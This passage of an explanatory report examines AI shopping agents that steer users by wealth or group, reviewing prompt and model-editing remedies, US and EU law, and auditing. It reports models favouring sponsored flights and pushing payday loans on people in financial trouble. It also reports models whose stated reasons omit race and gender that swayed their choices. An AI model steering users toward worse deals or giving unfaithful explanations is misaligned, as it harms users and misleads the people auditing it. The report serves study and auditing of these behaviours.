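A lower rate doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, as the comparison between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed. Wu and colleagues found that differences between high-status and low-status users persisted under all three instructions. In their clearest example, DeepSeek-R1 recommended the sponsored flight to 3–50% of high-status users and 51–99% of low-status users, depending on the instruction. This result is hard to interpret because the model recommended the sponsored flight far more often to high-status users in the main experiment, so either the instructions reversed the gap or the paper swapped the two groups' labels.

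Users give up almost nothing under the customer instruction here, because the two flights were nearly alike, but the website loses money. At a 10% commission, it earns $135 on a $1,350 ticket, so the only party that can add the instruction has a reason not to. Wu and colleagues argue that websites should be accountable for their chatbots' behaviour along with the companies that supply the models. Judging by the GPT results, adding a well-meant instruction isn't enough to meet that responsibility. The website also has to test the instruction on the model it uses, and again when the model changes.

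### Instructions from the user

Users can add their own instructions. Maier and colleagues tested four, none longer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI, keeping the website's request to favour sponsors in place. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
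|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

With the request for a table, 11 of the 12 models recommended the sponsored flight at most 1% of the time, while IBM's small Granite model recommended it 8% of the time. GPT-4o's rate fell from 45% to zero, a much larger drop than the website's customer instruction produced. The results barely depended on which language model judged the replies.

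The title of the study, *Just Ask for a Table*, overstates the table's role. The sentence that asked for a table also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule brought the open-weight models down to 2.4% without a table. To measure the table's own effect, an auditor would need to test a prompt that asks for a table but doesn't say how to choose a flight.

The study didn't compare wealthy and poor users under these prompts, but the low rates limit how large a gap could be. If half the users in each test were wealthy, an overall rate of 1% allows a gap of at most two percentage points, with 2% in one group and 0% in the other.

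The remedy works only for people who know about it, and that could create a new gap. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the average rates were 64.1% for high-status users and 48.6% for low-status users. Suppose 60% of high-status users and 20% of low-status users asked for a table, which cut their rate to 1%. The overall rates would become about 26% and 39%, so low-status users would get the bad recommendation more often. Maier and colleagues suggest teaching the trick in schools. A website could also show the table to everyone by default, though this would make the answer longer. The rule about the cheapest flight is less suitable as a default, because some users would rather pay more for a shorter trip.

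Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. When users in financial trouble asked for advice, the ten open-weight models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 trials. The researchers argue that a comparison wouldn't protect these users, who can't shop around, and that only safety training by the model's developer can. But they didn't try the four prompts on these requests, and a table of every way to cover the rent and what each costs might still help.

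The count of 958 may also be too high because the keyword search included any mention of a payday loan, even a warning against one. The researchers checked 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of up to about 10%.

### Telling the agent not to be biased

Another simple remedy is to instruct the model to treat all groups fairly. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) tested this on job and news recommendations. The researchers gave three small open-weight models ten items from a user's history and asked for five more. Some requests called the person "this user", while others used a pronoun or a role such as "a senior citizen". The researchers made these requests with and without three kinds of anti-bias instruction, and compared the resulting lists using the similarity scores from FaiRLLM.

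In the best case, an instruction to reflect on possible biases cut Llama's disparity between age groups in job recommendations by 74%, from an SNSV of 0.208 to 0.054. But all three instructions worsened Gemma's gender disparity in job recommendations, raising its SNSR from 0.061 to between 0.167 and 0.180. In the news test, telling the models to avoid gender bias led them to recommend a disproportionate number of stories about women when the request said "her".

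The instructions reduced usefulness mainly for Llama. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to what users later chose, one instruction lowered Llama's score for jobs from 0.42 to 0.34, and two lowered its score for news from 0.61 to 0.46. The paper's text and table differ on which instructions caused these drops.

An instruction that works in a simple test may also fail in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which job applicants to interview. Each prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With little other context, the applicants' race and gender made almost no difference. Adding realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White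 applicants and women over men. For Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

The gaps were hard to predict. When the prompt included details about Meta, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, then returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of applicants. The gaps persisted after the researchers removed diversity language, an obvious possible cause, from Meta's description.

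These were mid-2025 models screening applicants, and newer models serving shoppers may behave differently. Auditors should test an anti-bias instruction inside the full prompt that the product uses. Priyanshu and colleagues didn't test such an instruction, so we don't know whether one would stop agents from steering users by wealth.

### Editing the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried a remedy that doesn't rely on the model following an instruction. As a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for texts about different groups, such as Black and White people, to find the direction in which they differ. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

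v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If White applicants average 4 along the direction and Black applicants average 2, the edit sets every applicant's value to 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

In the realistic tests, the edit kept the gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also reduced gaps when a résumé signalled race by naming a historically Black college, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts. This makes the edit more promising than blocking a profile field, because it can also act on proxies.

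The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so only the developer or a company that runs an open-weight model itself can make it. A similar edit for wealth might shrink the flight gap, but it could also stop an agent from taking a tight budget into account when the user wants it to.

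### Can the agent's explanation replace an audit?

If agents reported what influenced them, users could spot unequal treatment. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, tested whether models' stated reasons match their choices. The groups in this study are the doctors the models recommend, not the patients who ask, but the test of explanations is relevant to both.

Seven models, six of them small and open-weight, repeatedly chose among five invented family doctors and gave a short reason. The researchers randomised each doctor's name, patient rating, fee and other details to estimate how much each one affected the choice. On average, a doctor had a 20% chance of being chosen. Raising the rating from 3.9 to 4.7 added 31.4 percentage points to that chance, and a woman's name added 2.5. Hispanic, South Asian and Black names added between 1.3 and 2.9 points compared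 with White-sounding names. Results also varied between names within the same group, so the ethnic and gender effects may partly reflect the particular names on the list.

The models' reasons mentioned ratings in 57% to 91% of cases, depending on the model, but gender and ethnicity in at most 0.03% each. Even fully accurate reasons would seldom mention gender, because an effect of 2.5 points is small. But that effect means women received about 53% of the recommendations instead of 50%, so gender must have changed at least 3% of the choices, about 100 times the rate at which the reasons mentioned it.

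Longer reasoning revealed no more about the influence of race or gender in the hiring study. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's race or gender changed, and the model's reasoning never mentioned either one.

An explanation that mentions a user's group is therefore a reason to investigate, but leaving the group out isn't evidence of equal treatment. A fact that users can check would protect them more than an explanation. For example, the agent could show the price of the cheapest flight that meets their request next to the price of the flight it recommends.

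## What does the law forbid, and what can auditors see?

No US federal or EU-wide law specifically forbids an agent from showing wealthy users more expensive flights. Discrimination laws protect listed characteristics such as race and sex, which rarely include wealth. Newer laws on personalised pricing do protect wealthy people, but only when a seller changes the price of the same item. Neither kind of law covers most steering, where the agent changes which items a user sees, but steering can be illegal if the agent misleads the user.

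### Discrimination in ordinary shopping

Title II of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin in hotels, restaurants, petrol stations and places of entertainment. It doesn't cover most shops or ban discrimination by sex.

Section 1981, which dates from 1866, partly fills the gap for race. It gives everyone the same right to make contracts that White citizens have, and buying a television is a contract. But the shopper has to prove intentional discrimination. Since the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling in *Comcast*, they must also prove that they would have been treated differently but for their race. A matched pair is good evidence that race made the difference, because only the name changes. It is weaker evidence of intent, since a company can run a biased model without meaning to discriminate. Many federal courts have also rejected claims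 from shoppers who got worse service but still completed their purchase, and most people who get a worse list from an agent would be in that position.

Some state laws go further. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers every kind of business and protects sex, disability and primary language as well as race, with damages of at least $4,000 per violation. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court applied it to businesses that gave women discounts, so a price gap between men and women can be illegal even if it looks like a harmless promotion. But the act also generally requires intent. If Amazon's Rufus fails on questions that leave out "is", speakers of some dialects get worse help, but that alone doesn't show that Amazon intended it.

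Credit and housing have stricter rules. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers sex, age and marital status as well as race, and the Fair Housing Act covers families with children and people with disabilities. Steering Black renters away from certain neighbourhoods is therefore much riskier legally than steering Black shoppers towards cheaper headphones.

Section 40127 of the federal transport code (GovInfo) forbids airlines from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, religion, sex or ancestry. Its text doesn't mention companies that only recommend or sell airline tickets.

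### Why wealth is rarely protected

Legislators mostly chose to protect characteristics that businesses had used to exclude people. Ability to pay is different, because sellers routinely take it into account. In 1991 the California Supreme Court let a landlord demand that tenants earn three times the rent, holding that the Unruh Act doesn't ban discrimination based on people's finances.

The exceptions mainly protect poor people in particular transactions. Lenders may not turn someone down because their income comes from public assistance, and many states and cities stop landlords from rejecting tenants with housing vouchers. Some European countries go further. Belgium's discrimination law lists wealth as a protected characteristic, so a rich traveller could try to bring a claim there. France's law protects people who are vulnerable because of their economic situation, so it wouldn't cover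 a rich traveller.

Wealth can also be a proxy for race. In 2022 the typical White household in the United States had about six times the wealth of the typical Black household, according to the Federal Reserve's survey. An agent that shows wealthy users more expensive flights will therefore tend to show them more often to White users. That could be disparate impact, but neither section 1981 nor the Unruh Act generally allows such claims.

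Disparate-impact claims have a firmer basis in housing, where the Supreme Court upheld them in 2015. The federal government has since retreated from enforcing them. An executive order of April 2025 made disparate-impact cases a low priority for agencies, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed dropping disparate impact from Regulation B, the detailed rules on credit discrimination. Anyone auditing a loan agent should therefore check which version of the regulation applied on the date of each test.

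The executive order can't repeal a statute or overturn a Supreme Court decision, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims over housing. The change in federal policy matters little for most other shopping, because federal law gave shoppers few such claims even before it.

### The four-fifths rule

US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for disparate impact in hiring in 1978:

selection ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

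A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of a disparity. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, the ratio was 6.45% ÷ 9.65% = 0.67. Morla and colleagues connect their hiring tests to the same federal guidelines. In one test, Claude Sonnet shortlisted 50% of applications with White men's names and 65% of those with Black women's, so the ratio for White men was at most 0.77.

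Auditors who apply the rule still need a significance test. If an agent approves one of two applicants from one group and both applicants from another, the ratio is 0.5, but the sample is far too small to show a real difference between the groups. The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 94% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.96, which passes easily, even though the lender refuses the second group three times as often.

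A ranked list is harder to fit into the formula, because the agent doesn't accept or reject the user. The auditor has to invent a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the first flight costs less than some limit. Suppose the results are:

| First flight costs less than | Poor users | Wealthy users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 60% | 30% | 0.50 |
| $400 | 95% | 85% | 0.89 |

The same lists fail with one limit and pass with the other. New York City's rules for auditing hiring software deal with a similar problem by having auditors count how many people in each group score above the median. An auditor of shopping agents could likewise count how many users in each group see a price below the median, which at least prevents the auditor from choosing a convenient limit afterwards. But this ignores the size of the difference, so a flight $1 above the median counts the same as one $500 above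 it.

The four-fifths rule works better when one outcome is clearly good. In the sponsored-flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, 35.9% of high-status users and 51.4% of low-status users were not recommended the overpriced flight, a ratio of 0.70. That ratio would fail the rule, but no US law applies it to social status.

### Laws on personalised prices

New York was the first state to regulate personalised pricing broadly. *Section 349-A* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires sellers that set a price with an algorithm using the customer's personal data to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". According to The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice*, a federal court upheld the requirement against a free-speech challenge, calling the notice "plainly factual".

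The label doesn't reveal which data the seller used, or whether the price went up or down. Auditors can still record which products carry it and compare those prices across accounts. A price that varies without a label is harder to interpret. The law defines personal data as anything that could reasonably be linked to a person or device, so even a random price experiment might need a label if the shop uses an account number to keep each customer in the same group.

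Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the seller a chance to comply. A court can then impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. It can also order the seller to stop, even if no one has proved that anyone lost money.

Three more states passed broad laws in 2026, all with exceptions for ordinary discounts and loyalty schemes. *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) compares these laws.

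| State | Sellers covered | What the law forbids | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Large food shops and food delivery services | Using personal data to charge someone more for most food | 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and food delivery services | Using personal data to set personalised prices | 1 February 2027 |
| New Jersey | Anyone who sells groceries | Using personal data to vary prices, up or down | 1 August 2027 |

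Maryland's law also has a rule that could apply to steering. The sellers it covers may not use data that reveals a legally protected characteristic, even by implication, to offer or advertise a product if this denies the customer an advantage that others get. A grocery app's agent might break this rule if it guessed a shopper's race from their name and used the guess to hide the best offers, even if every price stayed the same. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the company first gets 45 days to fix the problem.

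New Jersey lets shoppers sue for three times their loss, but it is unclear how a court would calculate that loss. If a shop uses personal data to charge $4.79 for eggs that others buy for $3.99, the loss could be 80 cents, or 39 cents if the court compared the price with an average of $4.40. An auditor's control accounts could provide a baseline price for the comparison.

New York may replace its label requirement with a ban. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state legislature passed the One Fair Price Act in June 2026, but that Governor Kathy Hochul hadn't signed it by mid-November. She has until the end of the year to decide. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Midyear Personalized Pricing Roundup* reports that the bill would raise the maximum penalty to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for later ones, or the seller's profits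 if greater. The bill would still allow discounts based only on past purchases, which can be a proxy for wealth.

Seattle also adopted a ban on surveillance pricing in October 2026, and New York City's council passed one on 12 November. New York's bill applies online and in shops (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). A statewide bill in California passed the Senate 22–14 but died when the Assembly didn't hold a final vote, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies After CA Assembly Buys Into Small Business Fear*. The White House has asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome (DLA Piper, 2026), so the state rules may not last.

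These laws don't depend on a list of protected groups. A seller is using personal data whether it charges someone more because of their wealth or because of their race. But New York's current law doesn't cover insurance, and the new bill would also exempt insurers, according to BTPM (2026).

The larger gap is steering, where an agent shows different users different products or shops. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) describes the New York ban as covering different prices charged to different customers for the same goods or services. An agent that shows one user a $91 seat and another a $601 seat doesn't change any price. An agent could even send a wealthy user to a shop that sells a television for $600 and a poor user to one that sells the same television for $500, and neither shop would have personalised its price.

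### European law

EU law covers ordinary shopping more fully. Directive 2000/43 bans discrimination based on race or ethnic origin in goods and services offered to the public, including housing. Directive 2004/113 does the same for sex, but it excludes education and the content of advertising. The ban on sex discrimination might therefore not cover a sponsored recommendation if a court treated it as an advert.

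Both directives cover indirect discrimination, the EU's counterpart to disparate impact. A neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage breaks the law unless the company can show that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A company might argue that its agent estimates wealth to make useful suggestions, but it would be hard to show that this is necessary, since the agent could ask users about their budget.

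A Bulgarian case from 2015 shows how a neighbourhood can act as a proxy for ethnicity. An electricity company placed its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but under two metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper there who wasn't Roma complained, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the law protected her too. An agent that gave worse offers to everyone in a mostly Roma postcode could lead to the same kind of claim.

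Sellers in the EU may personalise prices, but since 2022 they have had to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price. The Commission asked about personalised pricing again in its 2025 consultation on a planned Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law for online services.

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, or if they assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Their makers must check training data for bias, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. An agent that only chooses among plans whose prices insurers have already set may fall outside this category, even if it shows wealthy users much more expensive plans.

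Since February 2025, one part of the AI Act has banned systems that exploit a person's social or economic situation in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that pushes payday loans on people who can't pay their rent might break this rule, but an agent that sells a rich traveller a better seat almost certainly wouldn't.

### Who is responsible

Three companies may contribute to a bad recommendation: the model's maker, the operator that turns the model into an agent, and the shop. New York's pricing law applies to whoever sets the price, which is normally the shop. In a steering case, the operator is the more natural target because it decides which data the agent can read and whether to favour sponsors. The maker may have caused the model's tendency to link wealth with expensive seats, but it often has no dealings with the shopper. For both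 ChatGPT and Muse, the maker is also the operator.

AB 316, a California law that the Consumer Federation of California lists among its 2025 successes, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't set out how the three companies should share the blame. In 2024, a federal judge ruled that the software firm Workday could face a discrimination claim as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. A shopper might try the same argument against the operator of an AI shopping agent, but the discrimination laws for shops are worded differently from those for employers.

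An audit that changes one part of the system at a time can help divide responsibility between the operator and the model's maker. If the gap between groups disappears when the operator removes its sponsorship instruction, the operator caused it. The maker is a more likely source if the gap appears with every operator that uses the model.

### What auditors may do

Companies' terms of service often forbid fake accounts or automated requests, which are the basic tools of a live audit. Christian Sandvig and other researchers asked a US court whether breaking such terms was a crime. In 2020 the court held that it wasn't, at least under the main federal law on computer misuse. A company can still close an auditor's account or sue for breach of contract.

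The risk is greater when the agent shops on another company's site. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because Perplexity's agent used customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but against Amazon's wishes. An auditor who tests an agent in a real shop may need the shop's consent as well as the user's.

Housing testers have unusually strong rights. In 1982 the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue a property company that had falsely said no flats were available, even though the tester never intended to rent one. Invented personas can't sue, but an audit that uses them can still provide evidence.

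In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users there and that the Commission has designated as very large. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study a risk to society, such as discrimination. Since October 2025, they have been able to apply to a national regulator, which can order the company to hand over data that isn't public.

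The Commission has designated Amazon's store, Zalando and Google Shopping as very large online platforms, so researchers can make a strong case for access to data about assistants built into these platforms. The companies must also offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling, which an auditor could use as a baseline for measuring steering.

Standalone chatbots are harder to classify. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold, but researchers have no right to a service's data until the Commission designates it. Even then, a designation as a search engine might not cover an agent that reads email and buys things.

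US law gives outside researchers no similar right, though regulators can demand records. Smalley reports that in October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including airlines, Uber and Walmart, to answer questions about how they use personal data to set prices. In New York, consumer complaints can also start an investigation, so an outside audit may be most useful for showing a regulator where to look.

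### Data about race that nobody may collect

To compare real users by race, an auditor has to know their race. EU data protection law restricts the use of data about ethnicity, health and religion, and the Court of Justice has applied the restriction to data that reveals such facts indirectly, so guessing people's ethnicity from their names doesn't avoid it. Auditors can ask for explicit consent or rely on an exception for research, but people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. The AI Act lets the makers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to correct bias under strict conditions, but that exception doesn't help outside auditors.

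US credit law has a similar conflict. Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about race, except for mortgages, where they have to collect it. As a result, mortgages are much easier to audit than credit cards. New Jersey's pricing law may create another obstacle, because sellers that use personal data for a permitted discount can't use it for any other purpose without consent. A shop might therefore need its customers' consent to check whether its loyalty discounts reach all groups equally.

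Invented personas avoid most of these problems because they contain no real person's data. Auditors can use them to show that an agent responds to a signal of race, but not to determine how many real customers it has harmed.

### An agent that shows wealthy users dearer flights

Suppose an agent reads an email about investments and recommends a $601 flight when a $91 one is available. Whether that is legal depends on what the user asked for, what the agent told them and who set the price.

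| What happened | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for any flight, and everyone pays the same fare for each seat | Probably legal | Probably legal under discrimination law, but using the email may break data protection rules |
| The user asked for the cheapest flight, and the agent implied that the $601 one was the cheapest | Possibly a deceptive practice | Possibly a misleading practice |
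| An airline paid for the recommendation, and the agent hid this | Possibly a deceptive practice | Probably banned, if the recommendation counts as a search result |
| The airline raised the fare because the user seemed rich | No general federal ban; state pricing laws may not apply | Legal if the airline discloses it |
| The agent chose the flight because of the user's race | Possibly illegal under section 1981 | Direct discrimination |

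State pricing laws may not apply to air fares because a 1978 federal law bars states from regulating airlines' prices. New York might therefore be able to enforce its label requirement against a hotel but not an airline. Federal law also bars "unreasonable discrimination" on international flights, according to GovInfo. That ban could apply to the New York to Mumbai route in the sponsorship experiment, but only if the airline itself discriminated. It would not apply to the domestic route from Denver to Chicago.

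For an open-ended request, the strongest objection in Europe is to the agent using the user's email to estimate their wealth. Data protection law there generally lets companies use personal data only for purposes compatible with the one they collected it for, a rule that resembles the contextual integrity test. Whether estimating wealth is compatible would depend on what the operator told the user when they connected their inbox.

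A deception claim is strongest when the user asked for the cheapest flight, as in the tests where Gemini 2.5 Flash still gave wealthy personas more expensive ones. But the price alone doesn't prove deception, because the agent may have made clear that a cheaper flight existed. An auditor who wants the results to be useful in court should therefore save the agent's full reply and a record of the cheaper flights on sale at the time.
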